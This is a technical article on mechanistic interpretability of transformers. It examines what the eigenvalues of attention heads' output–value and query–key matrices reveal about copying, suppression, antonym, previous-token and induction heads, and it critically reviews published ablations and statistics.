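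As of October 2026, there seems to be no published study that applies a Dunford decomposition, exact or approximate, to the matrices of a trained transformer. The closest work builds Jordan blocks into the architecture. Zhang (2026), in *Jordan-RoPE*, a single-author preprint, modifies the rotary position encoding. In complex notation, ordinary RoPE multiplies a pair of coordinates by $e^{i\omega d}$ at distance $d$. Zhang puts two such pairs into one Jordan block, and the encoding becomes

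$$e^{d(i\omega I + \eta N)} = e^{i\omega d}\,(I + \eta\, d\, N), \qquad N = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the nilpotent part. Attention scores can now contain the term $d\,e^{i\omega d}$, a rotation whose size grows with distance. Because the new map is not a pure rotation, queries and keys need different versions of it for the score to depend on distance alone. The extra term helped on synthetic tasks designed to reward it and, in one variant, on a dataset of music. In small tests on Wikipedia text it was useful mainly as a weak correction on top of ALiBi's distance penalty. The chain survives training here because it is part of the formula, and the optimiser never has to find it.

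## What do the eigenvalues of the output–value weights say about what a head copies?

The eigenvectors of $W_{OV}$ are the inputs that a head maps to multiples of themselves. This is the property that matters for copying, even though a head applies $W_{OV}$ only once in each pass through the model. Elhage and colleagues based a statistic for finding copying heads on this property.

### From tokens to tokens

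To talk about copying a token, we have to extend $W_{OV}$ at both ends, with the embedding matrix $W_E$ (from tokens to stream vectors) and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ (from stream vectors to token scores). The product

$$M = W_U W_{OV} W_E$$

has one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. The column for "cat" lists how much the head adds to each token's score if it puts all its attention on "cat". The diagonal entry in that column is the effect of "cat" on its own score.

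For a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, $M$ has about 2.5 billion entries, too many to read. But each head in GPT-2 small has only 64 dimensions, so $M$ has at most 64 nonzero eigenvalues. These are also the nonzero eigenvalues of the 64 by 64 matrix $W_V W_E W_U W_O$.

An eigenvector of $M$ is a weighted combination of tokens. The weights usually have both signs, so it picks out two groups, perhaps singular nouns and plural nouns. If the eigenvalue is positive, then very roughly the tokens in each group raise the scores of their own group and lower those of the other. If it is negative, they do the reverse. The statistic is

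$$c = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}$$

It is 1 when all nonzero eigenvalues are positive real numbers and −1 when all are negative real numbers. For random weights it should be close to 0, because positive and negative eigenvalues are equally likely.

In a one-layer model without MLPs, Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads were significantly copying, and inspecting the entries of $M$ by hand gave the same impression. In a two-layer model, all the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues, as the explanation of induction predicts. Elhage and colleagues had identified these heads by how they read from an earlier head, which did not guarantee positive eigenvalues. This evidence shows that the eigenvalues agree with other measures, but it does not include a test of whether removing eigenvectors stops the copying.

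### Three heads with a two-word vocabulary

Suppose the only tokens are "hot" and "cold", in that order. A head that purely copies has the identity matrix

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both eigenvalues are 1, so $c = 1$.

A head that swaps antonyms has

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

with eigenvalues 1 and −1, so $c = 0$. The eigenvectors are informative here. The one for 1 is $(1,1)$, which stands for what the words share, and the head preserves it. The one for −1 is $(1,-1)$, the contrast between the words, which the head reverses. An antonym head has to do both, because "cold" is still a word about temperature.

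The third case is a rotation, here by 60 degrees:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.87 \\ 0.87 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are $0.5 \pm 0.87i$, each of size 1. The imaginary parts cancel in the sum, so $c = 0.5$. Each word raises its own score by 0.5, but "hot" raises the score of "cold" by more than that, and "cold" lowers the score of "hot". For a quarter turn, $c$ would be 0.

Rotations arise more naturally in cycles of more than two words. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti et al., 2024) describes successor heads, which raise the score of the next item in a sequence such as the days of the week. A perfect successor head would send each of the seven days to the next, and its seven eigenvalues would be evenly spaced around a circle centered at zero. They would sum to zero, so $c = 0$, as for the antonym head and for random weights.

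The *Primer* also describes the copying statistic as the *number* of positive real eigenvalues, which is a different measure. A head with nine eigenvalues of 1 and one of −10 looks like a copier by that count, but its $c$ is −0.05.

### An average over the vocabulary

The numerator of $c$ is the trace of $M$, so we can also write

$$c = \frac{\sum_t M_{tt}}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}$$

where $t$ runs over all tokens. The sign of $c$ is therefore just the sign of the average effect of a token on its own score. We only need eigenvalues for the denominator. Every token counts equally in this average, including tokens that the model almost never meets.

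Because $c$ is an average, it can hide how a head treats individual tokens. If "hot" raises its own score by 5, "cold" lowers its own by 1, and neither affects the other, then $c = 4/6$, or 0.67. This looks like a decent copying head, although it suppresses half its vocabulary. If "hot" instead raises its own score by 1 and "cold" lowers its own by 1, the eigenvalues are 1 and −1, the same as for the antonym head, even though the two heads behave very differently.

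Even a perfect value of 1 doesn't guarantee that a head copies every token. Take

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -2.5 \\ 1.5 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are 1.5 and 0.5, so $c = 1$, but "cold" lowers its own score by 1. Elhage and colleagues warned about this exception, which can happen because the eigenvectors of $M$ need not be perpendicular. They say that positive eigenvalues mean a head is copying "on average", and consider such eigenvalues quite strong evidence of copying but not proof. They also doubt that copying has one correct definition. In somewhat larger models, they often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, plurality and tense from nearby words, rather than individual tokens. This helps with pronouns and verb forms.

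A head can also have $c = 1$ without changing the model's predictions, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the softmax output unchanged. For example, if every entry of a two-word $M$ is 1, the head does exactly this, yet the eigenvalues are 2 and 0, so $c = 1$. We can fix this by subtracting the mean of each column of $M$ before computing the eigenvalues.

### Reading the table directly

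As an alternative, Elhage and colleagues considered counting how often a token raises its own score more than any other token's. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) do essentially this and extend it to 19 other relations, such as word to antonym and country to capital. For each relation, they take a list of token pairs and compute the share of pairs for which the head, given the first token, ranks the second near the top. They apply this to six models, from GPT-2 XL to Llama 3.1 70B.

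The scores predict behaviour fairly well. In Llama 3.1 8B, Elhelo and Geva compared them with each head's output on short prompts. Across heads, the correlation was 0.73 for copying in general, 0.95 for copying names and 0.86 for antonyms.

They also ablated the highest-scoring heads in Pythia 12B, setting the output of up to 150 heads at a time to zero, and compared this with ablating random heads.

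| Task | Accuracy before | Without the highest-scoring heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| Copying names | 100% | 24% | 100% |
| Country to capital | 97% | 0% | 95% |

Accuracy on other tasks mostly fell much less. Removing the copying heads, for example, lowered it from 95% to 88%. There seems to be no comparable ablation of heads chosen by the eigenvalue statistic.

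Eigenvalues are especially uninformative about the heads in the last row of the table. A head that turns "France" into "Paris" but doesn't turn "Paris" into "France" has the same structure as the earlier 2 by 2 matrix, which has gain 3 and no nonzero eigenvalues. The model can't do the task without these heads, but their contribution may not appear in the eigenvalues at all.

### Negative eigenvalues

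If positive eigenvalues suggest copying, negative ones would most naturally suggest suppression. Suppression is common. Elhelo and Geva found that 20% to 36% of the heads they could classify suppress the target of at least one relation.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies the best-understood case, a head in layer 10 of GPT-2 small. If the text so far is "All's fair in love and", earlier layers may predict "love" again because it has just occurred. When they do, the head attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which raises the probability of "war".

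McDougall and colleagues used the diagonal of the token table rather than eigenvalues. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, the attended token itself was among the ten tokens whose scores the head lowered most. On real text, the figure was 78.2% when the head attended strongly to a token.

In their ablation, they kept only the part of the head's output that lowers the score of each attended token. This preserved 81.1% of the head's effect on the model's predictions, measured against removing its direct effect altogether. When they also let the head act only on tokens the model was already predicting, 76.9% remained. So the negative self-effect is most of what this head does. Its trace and $c$ are presumably both negative, but knowing that would add little to what the diagonal already shows.

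Antonym heads, which map words to their opposites, also have negative eigenvalues, but for a different reason. An informal survey used 54 pairs of antonyms to test 13 models with 70 million to 3 billion parameters, and 11 appeared to contain such a head. The best head in Pythia 1B gave the listed opposite the highest score for a little over 60% of the words, and some of its errors were reasonable, such as "soft" for "loud".

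The largest eigenvalues of these heads were mostly negative and almost real, with sizes close to 1. This partly fits the swap matrix, in which the contrast between two words changes sign. But a pure swap also has a positive eigenvalue of the same size. One possible explanation is that some antonym heads suppress the original word as well, as one head in Pythia 2.8B does. In the two-word example this gives

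$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -0.5 & 1 \\ 1 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

whose eigenvalues are 0.5 and −1.5, so the negative one dominates.

The ablation evidence supports a role for the heads in handling antonyms more strongly than a role for their eigenvectors. In four models, the survey removed each head in turn and measured the loss on a list of antonym pairs. Removing the head with the highest antonym score increased the loss most in two of the four. An attempt to isolate and manipulate the reversing directions was inconclusive, so it remains a guess that these eigenvectors carry the contrast between opposites. The eigenvalues alone can't establish this, because a head that suppresses everything it attends to would also have negative eigenvalues.

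### A model with two heads

A very small model offers a better chance of connecting a spectrum to a complete algorithm. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025), a single-author preprint, trained a one-layer model with no MLP or normalisation on a simplified language task. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right continuation is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Adhikari reduced such sentences to three names between two markers, so the model should follow "John Mary John" with "Mary". There were six names to choose from, which gave 60 possible sequences.

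With one head, the model gave each of the two names a probability of about one half. With two heads and the same number of parameters, it was always right. (Every training batch contained all 60 sequences, so this doesn't test generalisation.)

The first of the two heads attends to the first two names, and its output points mostly towards the sum of their vectors. The second head's output points mostly towards the correct name's vector minus the incorrect name's. When the model adds these outputs, the incorrect name's vector roughly cancels.

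The output–value spectra fit this division. Adhikari interprets the first head's spectrum as that of a copying head. Half of the second head's eigenvalues are real and positive, and the other half are complex with negative real parts. He takes this to mean that the head copies in some directions and inverts with a rotation in others.

But the second head's spectrum can't explain the contrast without its attention pattern. The same matrix acts on both names, and attention weights are never negative. If the head attended equally to the two names, the part of its output that depends on them would be the same whichever was correct, so it has to weight them unequally to separate them. The failed one-head model didn't do this. Its output–value matrix also raised each name's own score and slightly lowered the others, as a copying head's should, but the head attended almost uniformly and so couldn't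 favor the correct name.

Adhikari retrained the model without position information, which cut accuracy to about 70%, and removed connections between layers in a separate two-layer model. Neither of Adhikari's ablations tests the spectral interpretation, because neither deletes an eigenvector of an output–value matrix. Doing so would be easy in a model this small.

### Heads that nearly repeat themselves

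Feng and Li found a more extreme spectral pattern in 4% to 8% of heads in six models, where $W_{OV}$ is a near-projection. If $W_{OV}^2 = \alpha W_{OV}$ exactly, then $W_V W_O$ is $\alpha$ times the identity, and every nonzero eigenvalue of $W_{OV}$ equals $\alpha$. The copying statistic computed for $W_{OV}$ itself would then be exactly 1 or −1.

It is tempting to read these as ideal copying heads, but most of those in large models have the wrong sign for that. In the three largest models, with 13 to 235 billion parameters, $\alpha$ is negative in 69% to 76% of them. They could be suppressing heads, but the algebra doesn't require that either. Consider

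$$W_{OV} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 5 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

which equals its own square and has eigenvalues 1 and 0. It preserves the first feature, but it also converts the second feature into the first with a gain of 5, and that is its larger effect. The step from the stream to tokens matters as well. The eigenvalues of $M$ are those of $W_V W_E W_U W_O$, and the embedding matrices in the middle can change both their sizes and their signs.

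The pattern is much stronger than in a null model. Feng and Li score how close $W_{OV}^2$ is to a multiple of $W_{OV}$ on a scale from 0 to 1, and count heads above 0.9. When they paired each head's $W_O$ with a $W_V$ from elsewhere in the same layer, no pair scored above 0.9 and typical scores were about 0.0001. They also tested all 7,304 heads of nine models by keeping each head's singular values and the subspaces it reads from and writes to, and scrambling only how the read directions map to the write directions. The median score fell from 0.336 to 0.0001. Training therefore produces a specific match between what a head reads and what it writes, even in most heads below the cutoff.

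The purpose of the match is unknown. On ordinary text in four models, feeding a high-scoring head's output back through its own $W_{OV}$ mostly preserved the output's direction, so the pattern includes directions that the model uses. But no ablation shows that predictions depend on the match.

### Attention, MLPs and normalisation

The entries of $M$ are calculated as if a head attended fully to one token and the stream there contained only that token's embedding. Because the first assumption leaves out $W_{QK}$, a head can have $c = 1$ and still copy almost nothing if it attends mostly to an attention sink. In the one-layer models, copying heads attended mainly to tokens that could plausibly come next, and their copying would have been useless without this selectivity. A head may also behave differently in different contexts. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between the weight-based score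 and the head's output for "word to last letter" was 0.67 when Elhelo and Geva made the head attend only to the word itself, and 0.36 with its normal attention.

The second assumption fails after the first layer, because the first MLP changes the token vectors considerably. McDougall and colleagues therefore replaced $W_E$ with the output of the first MLP for each token. This still gives a token-by-token table, but its values depend on the embedding, so anyone reporting a copying statistic for a head in a deep model should say which embedding they used. Elhelo and Geva used the raw embeddings and could classify few heads in the early layers.

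Later layers can also transform what a head writes. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) examined an induction head that helps a model with 13 billion parameters translate between English, French and German. The head attends to the matching word in the other language, but it scored only 0.20 on a behavioural test of copying, against 0.89 for a head that copies literally. They suspect that later layers have to process its output further. $M$ contains only the direct route from the head to the model's output scores, so it omits any contribution that passes through later layers.

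Normalisation can change the sign of $c$, even though it mostly divides each token's vector by a positive number, which can't turn a token's promotion of itself into suppression. The sign can change because token vectors differ in length, and the model evens out these lengths before the head reads them. In the earlier example, "hot" raised its own score by 5 and "cold" lowered its own by 1, which gave $c = 0.67$. If the embedding of "hot" is ten times as long as that of "cold", the effects after normalisation are in the ratio 0.5 to −1, and $c$ is −0.33.

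## What do the eigenvalues of the query–key weights say about where a head looks?

Where a head attends depends on $W_{QK}$. Its eigenvectors are harder to interpret than those of $W_{OV}$, so researchers usually start by splitting the matrix into two parts whose effects on the attention scores are easy to describe.

### A symmetric half and an antisymmetric half

$$W_{QK} = S + T, \qquad S = \tfrac12\left(W_{QK} + W_{QK}^\top\right), \qquad T = \tfrac12\left(W_{QK} - W_{QK}^\top\right)$$

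$S$ is symmetric, and $T$ is antisymmetric, which means that transposing it reverses its sign. For any two stream vectors $x$ and $y$,

$$x^\top S\, y = y^\top S\, x, \qquad x^\top T\, y = -\,y^\top T\, x$$

Suppose a verb's query scores 5 against its subject's key, while the subject's query scores 1 against the verb's key. The symmetric part $S$ of the query–key matrix contributes 3 to both scores, and the antisymmetric part $T$ contributes 2 to the first and −2 to the second. $T$ contributes nothing to the score between two identical vectors, so that score depends only on $S$. The eigenvalues of $S$ are all real, and the nonzero eigenvalues of $T$ are all imaginary.

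GPT-2 and similar models use only one of the two scores for a pair of tokens, because the causal mask hides the later token from the earlier one. A head with a symmetric $W_{QK}$ can therefore still attend to earlier tokens. The mask also makes ablations harder to interpret. If we delete $T$, the score $s_{ij}$ becomes $\tfrac12(s_{ij} + s_{ji})$, and if we delete $S$, it becomes $\tfrac12(s_{ij} - s_{ji})$. Both versions keep half of the score that the model uses, and they differ only in whether they add or subtract half of $s_{ji}$, which the mask would have hidden.

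Jamil and Kapadia (2026), in *The Routing and Filtering Structure of Attention*, split the table of raw scores for a given text in the same way. They call the antisymmetric half "routing", because it favours one direction between two tokens, and the symmetric half "filtering". They call all 1,776 heads in their five models "dynamically unstable", because every head's score table has an eigenvalue with a positive real part. But this kind of instability isn't a property of what the head does. A transformer never multiplies anything by its raw scores, and adding a large enough constant to all of them would give any head such an eigenvalue without changing the softmax output.

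### What random weights look like

The random value of 0.707 for the antisymmetric share, $\|T\|_F / \|W_{QK}\|_F$, follows from expanding the squared norms:

$$\|S\|_F^2 = \tfrac12\|W_{QK}\|_F^2 + \tfrac12\operatorname{tr}(W_{QK}^2), \qquad \|T\|_F^2 = \tfrac12\|W_{QK}\|_F^2 - \tfrac12\operatorname{tr}(W_{QK}^2)$$

The trace here is the sum of each matrix entry multiplied by its mirror image across the diagonal. If the matrix is uncorrelated with its transpose, positive and negative products nearly cancel. The symmetric and antisymmetric parts then each have about half of the squared norm, so the antisymmetric share of the norm itself is about $1/\sqrt2$. O'Desky shows that when $W_Q$ and $W_K$ have independent Gaussian entries, the symmetric part has on average exactly $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{1}{2d}$ of the squared norm, whatever the dimension of the head. In GPT-2 small, this is 0.5007.

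The trace of $W_{QK}^2$ is also the sum of the squared eigenvalues. If we write each eigenvalue as $a + bi$, then

$$\|S\|_F^2 - \|T\|_F^2 = \sum (a^2 - b^2)$$

The antisymmetric share is therefore above 0.707 exactly when the imaginary parts of the eigenvalues outweigh the real parts, so it already contains much of the same information.

A head with a share of 0.707 may still have learned something. Suppose $W_{QK}$ is the earlier matrix $\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$. It gives a high score when the query's token has the first feature and the key's token has the second, and it gives the reverse pairing a score of zero. A head in which verbs attend to subjects but subjects never attend to verbs would be like this. The matrix is entirely one-directional, and its antisymmetric share is exactly 0.707. A head must penalise the reverse pairing to exceed that value.

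### Symmetry and the training objective

Some models, such as BERT, learn by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides. In *The underlying structures of self-attention*, Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025) argue that this training makes $W_{QK}$ symmetric. When token $j$ helps to predict token $i$, a training step adds a multiple of $x_i x_j^\top$ to $W_{QK}$. In a model like BERT, $i$ also helps to predict $j$, which adds a multiple of $x_j x_i^\top$. If the two multiples are similar, their sum is nearly symmetric. Training a model to predict the next token adds only one of the two.

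The prediction holds across many pretrained language models, including versions of BERT, GPT, Llama 3 and Mistral, and across vision and audio models. The query–key weights are consistently more symmetric in models trained in both directions than in those trained in one. Saponati and colleagues also trained 12-layer models of both kinds from scratch. Symmetry started at the random level in each model and then grew much more in the bidirectional ones.

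They also report that in next-token models, a few columns of $W_{QK}$ have much larger norms than the rest. Each column multiplies one coordinate of the attended token's vector. Rotating the residual stream doesn't change the antisymmetric share, but it mixes the columns, so the pattern of column norms depends on the coordinates in which the model was trained.

Next-token models are still more symmetric than chance. All fourteen models O'Desky studied are of this type, and in each, between 76% and 99% of heads have a larger symmetric part than random weights would give on average. The argument about training in both directions can't explain this, and O'Desky lists it as unexplained.

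Jamil and Kapadia measure asymmetry in the scores on actual text by dividing the norm of the antisymmetric half of the score table by that of the symmetric half. The median is about 0.7 in BERT, below 0.7 in the GPT-2 models and 0.39 in Pythia-410M, so by this measure BERT is not the most symmetric. A constant added to every score counts as symmetric in this ratio, although the softmax discards it. Text also uses only some parts of $W_{QK}$. In the GPT-2 and Pythia models, the antisymmetric half of the scores has an effective rank (roughly, the number of patterns of similar strength) of 2 to 5, and the rank of the weights is two to seven times higher. The six texts had only 10 to 49 tokens, which may explain part of this gap.

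Bidirectional models can train faster when $W_{QK}$ starts out symmetric. Saponati and colleagues initialised $W_Q$ and $W_K$ to give it this symmetry, and four-layer models reached the ordinary model's final loss in 26% to 73% fewer epochs on three datasets. With twelve layers the reduction was 0% to 35%, and the final loss was slightly worse on one dataset. The matrices became less symmetric during training but remained more symmetric than randomly initialised ones.

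### A head that avoids its own token

Head L1H5 in GPT-2 small (layer 1, head 5, counting from zero) is the one whose 33 negative eigenvalues have an algebraic explanation. In this head, "red" attends to "blue" and "green", and "cat" attends to "dog", but "red" doesn't attend to another "red". If the text contains nothing related, the head attends to the first token.

An informal case study traced this to $S$. Removing position information and the output of the first attention layer made almost no difference, so the head works from token identity alone. $S$ by itself reproduced the whole pattern of scores. If $p_k$ are the perpendicular eigenvectors of $S$, of length 1, a vector's score with itself is

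$$x^\top S\, x = \sum_k \lambda_k\,(p_k \cdot x)^2$$

and negative eigenvalues lower it. A small example shows how this can produce both halves of the behaviour. Let $S$ have eigenvalue 2 in a direction for "is a colour" and −1 in one direction for "is red" and another for "is blue". Then "red" is $(1,1,0)$ and "blue" is $(1,0,1)$. The score of "red" with "blue" is 2, its score with itself is $2 - 1 = 1$, and its score with "dog", which has none of these features, is 0.

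The case study tested this by multiplying all negative eigenvalues by a constant and recomputing the scores. Self-scores rose with a factor of 0 and rose further with −0.5, while related words still matched. In the example, the score of "red" with itself goes from 1 to 2 and then to 2.5, while its score with "blue" stays at 2.

This is weaker causal evidence than it looks, because half of the result was guaranteed. By the formula, shrinking negative eigenvalues can only raise self-scores, for every token and in every head. The algebra doesn't guarantee that related words will still match afterwards, so the fact that they did suggests that the negative directions of L1H5 hold what distinguishes "red" from "blue", and not what they share. Repeating the intervention on other heads would show how unusual this is. The intervention also changed only a table of scores, so we can't tell from it whether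 the model's predictions depend on these directions.

The signs of the eigenvalues split evenly, but their sizes vary between heads. By O'Desky's classification, the positive eigenvalues of $S$ are clearly larger in 37% of GPT-2 small's heads, the negative ones are clearly larger in 29%, and the two are about balanced in the rest. Across all 9,512 heads, the figures are 57% and 14%. O'Desky considers such measures useful for sorting heads but says they don't identify what a head computes.

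The same goes for taxonomies based on the whole distribution of values. One informal taxonomy sorted the heads of the Qwen3 models by the squared singular values of their $W_{QK}$, using six clusters to keep the plots readable. The average of each cluster closely followed a gamma distribution. O'Desky found that gamma distributions also fit the sizes of eigenvalues, but lognormal and Weibull distributions fit about equally well, so the gamma shape isn't special. Neither project tested whether heads with similar distributions have similar functions, and a taxonomy would need that to be useful for finding circuits.

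### Complex eigenvalues as angles

Take a $W_{QK}$ that turns the plane through an angle $\varphi$ and multiplies lengths by $r$:

$$W_{QK} = r\begin{pmatrix} \cos\varphi & -\sin\varphi \\ \sin\varphi & \cos\varphi \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \lambda = r(\cos\varphi \pm i\sin\varphi)$$

If $x$ and $y$ have length 1 and point at angles $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the score of $x$ with $y$ is $r\cos(\alpha - \beta - \varphi)$, which is highest when $y$ lies $\varphi$ behind $x$. So a head with a positive real eigenvalue gives the highest score to vectors that point in the same direction as the query's vector. If the eigenvalue is negative, the highest score goes to vectors that point in the opposite direction, and if it is complex, to vectors at a fixed angle from the query's.

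Complex eigenvalues give a head a natural way to find the previous token. If the stream stores position as a point on a circle that advances by an angle $\omega$ per token, then setting $\varphi = \omega$ gives the score $r\cos((i - j - 1)\,\omega)$, which peaks at $j = i - 1$. But a model with learned absolute positions doesn't need complex eigenvalues. It can use a symmetric matrix that scores each position highly against both of its neighbours, because the mask hides the next token. With ALiBi, the distance penalty is separate from $W_{QK}$.

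RoPE makes angles hard to avoid. A pair of coordinates that turns by $\theta$ per token contributes a score proportional to

$$\cos\left(\theta\,(i-j) - \varphi\right)$$

where $\varphi$ is how far the key is ahead of the query before RoPE rotates them. For the peak to fall on the previous token, $\varphi$ has to equal $\theta$. The simplest way to arrange this for all tokens is for $W_K$ to do the same as $W_Q$ and then turn each pair by its own $\theta$. Call this turn $R$. Then $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top R\, W_Q$, and if the rows of $W_Q$ are perpendicular and equally long, its nonzero eigenvalues are multiples of $\cos\theta \pm i\sin\theta$. The fastest pair usually turns by one radian, about 57 degrees, which makes the imaginary part (0.84) larger than the real part (0.54). Slow pairs would give almost real eigenvalues, but they also barely distinguish one position from the next. In Llama-3-8B,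 previous-token heads do tend to rely on the fast pairs.

### Previous-token heads in seven models

Li's preprint of July 2026 tests whether trained heads follow this reasoning. For each head, Li divides the total size of the eigenvalues' imaginary parts by the total size of the eigenvalues. This imaginary share is about 0.61 for random weights. He then ranks all the heads in a model by this share and checks where the five strongest previous-token heads fall. A head at the 89th percentile has a higher imaginary share than 89% of the model's heads.

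| Model | Position scheme | Median percentile of the five heads |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Learned absolute | 21 |
| OPT-1.3B | Learned absolute | 23 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | Learned absolute | 14 |
| BLOOM-1b1 | ALiBi | 26 |
| Pythia-410m | RoPE on 25% of coordinates | 89 |
| Pythia-1.4B | RoPE on 25% of coordinates | 85 |
| Llama-3-8B | RoPE on all coordinates | 79 |

The separation is perfect with the top five heads, and also with the top one, three or ten. Head size doesn't explain the separation, because GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and Pythia-410m all have 64-dimensional heads.

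Only one of the 35 ways to choose three models out of seven picks the three with the highest values, so an exact permutation test gives p = 1/35, or 0.029, the smallest value this design allows. I consider this suggestive, because two of the three RoPE models belong to the same family and only one model uses ALiBi.

The result also depends on looking only at the strongest heads. Over all heads, the correlation between imaginary share and previous-token behaviour is positive in all seven models, and it is higher in GPT-Neo (0.41) than in Llama (0.38). In GPT-2, this correlation and the strongest-heads statistic point in opposite directions. Li attributes this to the many heads that hardly attend to the previous token, which may well be right. But the p-value is already the lowest the test can give, so there is no room to correct for having tried more than one statistic.

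The term "rotational" also needs care, because the strong previous-token heads in RoPE models have an imaginary share close to 0.61, the random value. They stand out because the typical head's share in these models has fallen to between 0.40 and 0.45. A search for the heads whose imaginary share changed most during training would miss them.

To test whether RoPE explains the link between imaginary share and previous-token behaviour, Li measured how much of the link remained after controlling for how each head uses the rotating pairs, with the antisymmetric share also accounted for. The controls removed 70% to 98% of the link in Llama, depending on the method, and 10% to 61% in the Pythia models. When Li scrambled which coordinates formed a pair, the controls still removed 31% to 38% in the Pythia models, so a good part of the effect comes from using the rotated coordinates at all and not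 from the particular angles.

### Removing one half, or only the phase

Li replaced the $W_{QK}$ of one head at a time in GPT-2 small with either $S$ or $T$ and measured the loss on ordinary text. Over all 144 heads, the loss increases add up to 2.60 for removing $S$ and 0.39 for removing $T$, so by this measure the symmetric half matters 6.7 times as much. Removing $T$ from a single head never raised the loss by more than 0.02.

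The model still needs $T$. Jamil and Kapadia removed one half of the scores from every head of GPT-2 Large at once, and removing either half ruined the model. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts text, rose from 14 to 985 without the antisymmetric half and to 12,034 without the symmetric half. They emphasise that the second number is twelve times the first, but perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and the loss rose by 4.2 and 6.7 respectively, a ratio of only 1.6.

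The averages also don't show that a few heads depend heavily on $T$. On repeated random tokens, removing $T$ from head 5.1 (layer 5, head 1), one of GPT-2's known induction heads, raised the loss from 0.21 to 1.77, fifteen times the next-largest effect. Removing it from head 4.11, the main previous-token head, raised the loss by about half. Removing it from 5.5 and 6.9, two other well-known induction heads, had little effect. None of the spectral measures Li checked, including the antisymmetric share, the imaginary share and the size of $T$, predicted which heads would need $T$. All correlations were about 0.1 or less.

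Li predicted that induction heads would be strongly antisymmetric, but they turned out to be more symmetric than most heads, probably because the previous-token head's output lets them match like with like. The weights are consistent with this explanation. Li compared $W_{QK}$ for each of the three induction heads with what every earlier head writes, and the previous-token head, 4.11, was the best match each time. It is therefore odd that removing $T$ has its largest effect in the whole model on an induction head. Evidently, how antisymmetric a matrix is does not determine how much the head relies on its antisymmetric part.

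For the RoPE models, Li used a more precise ablation. Each rotating pair contributes a cosine term and a sine term to the score, both of which depend on distance. The cosine term is the same for one step back and one step ahead, so only the sine term can differ between the two directions. Li deleted the sine terms from one head at a time and measured the loss on repeated tokens.

| Model | Head with the largest effect | Rank as a previous-token head | Loss before | Loss after |
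|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410m | 5.2 | 1 of 384 | 0.52 | 2.24 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.11 | 1 of 384 | 0.56 | 1.11 |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.26 | 2 of 1,024 | 0.30 | 0.91 |

Impressively, the most affected head in each model was one of its two strongest previous-token heads. Between 92% and 99% of heads hardly mattered. Li overstates the result by describing it as eliminating induction. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens would give a loss of 10.8, so the damaged models still do most of the task.

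More importantly, this ablation doesn't change $W_{QK}$. That matrix gives the scores at distance zero, where every sine is zero, so it contains only the cosine terms, and deleting the sine terms changes none of its eigenvalues. The experiment shows that the RoPE phase is necessary for these heads to work as they do, but it can't show that the eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ are necessary too. The heads' behaviour changes here while the spectrum stays the same.

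### When the pattern appears, and what happens without it

To see whether the spectrum changes before the behaviour does, Li followed 22 public checkpoints each of Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m. Every head starts with the imaginary share of random weights. In both models, the main previous-token head forms between training steps 512 and 1,000, when its score for attending to the previous token jumps from 0.37 to 0.95. Over the same interval, the phase content of its weights rises from among the lowest in the model to the top tenth. The checkpoints are too far apart to show which change comes first. The typical head's imaginary share mostly falls later, as the training data increases another hundredfold. Li had also registered a test of whether the spectrum could identify the future previous-token head in advance, and it could not.

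To test whether the usual spectrum is necessary, Li trained two-layer models without MLPs on a task that requires induction. Each sequence has its own random rule for which token follows which, and the rule holds 90% of the time. Li trained some models with a penalty that made $W_{QK}$ almost perfectly symmetric, and others with a penalty that removed the sine terms. Each kind had five runs.

| Positions | Penalty | Steps until induction appears |
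|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute | None | 600 |
| Learned absolute | Symmetric $W_{QK}$ | 1,740 |
| RoPE | None | 940 |
| RoPE | Symmetric $W_{QK}$ | about 1,560 |
| RoPE | No sine terms | about 1,300 |

Every model eventually learned the task fully. With RoPE and a symmetric $W_{QK}$, the previous-token head treated distance just as it did without the penalty, because a symmetric $W_{QK}$ can still have sine terms. For example, suppose $W_K$ produces the same pair of numbers as $W_Q$ but in swapped order. $W_{QK}$ is then symmetric, but a token with the query $(1,0)$ has the key $(0,1)$, a quarter turn ahead. If most tokens share a component like this, the head can look a fixed distance back. Without sine terms, the models learned a different function of distance that still peaked at the previous token.

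Li concludes that the spectrum reflects the solution that training reached but is not required for it. The evidence that it is not required is fairly good, at least in small models, although each penalty blocked one route and left another open, and no run combined the two penalties. Jamil and Kapadia trained a larger model, with 125 million parameters, in which the score between two different tokens is purely antisymmetric and the only symmetric part is a penalty on each token's attention to itself. Its perplexity was 31.1, against 27.9 for an ordinary model of the same size. So a model trained this way from the beginning can largely do without the symmetric half, which is the half that matters most in GPT-2, though its perplexity is moderately higher.

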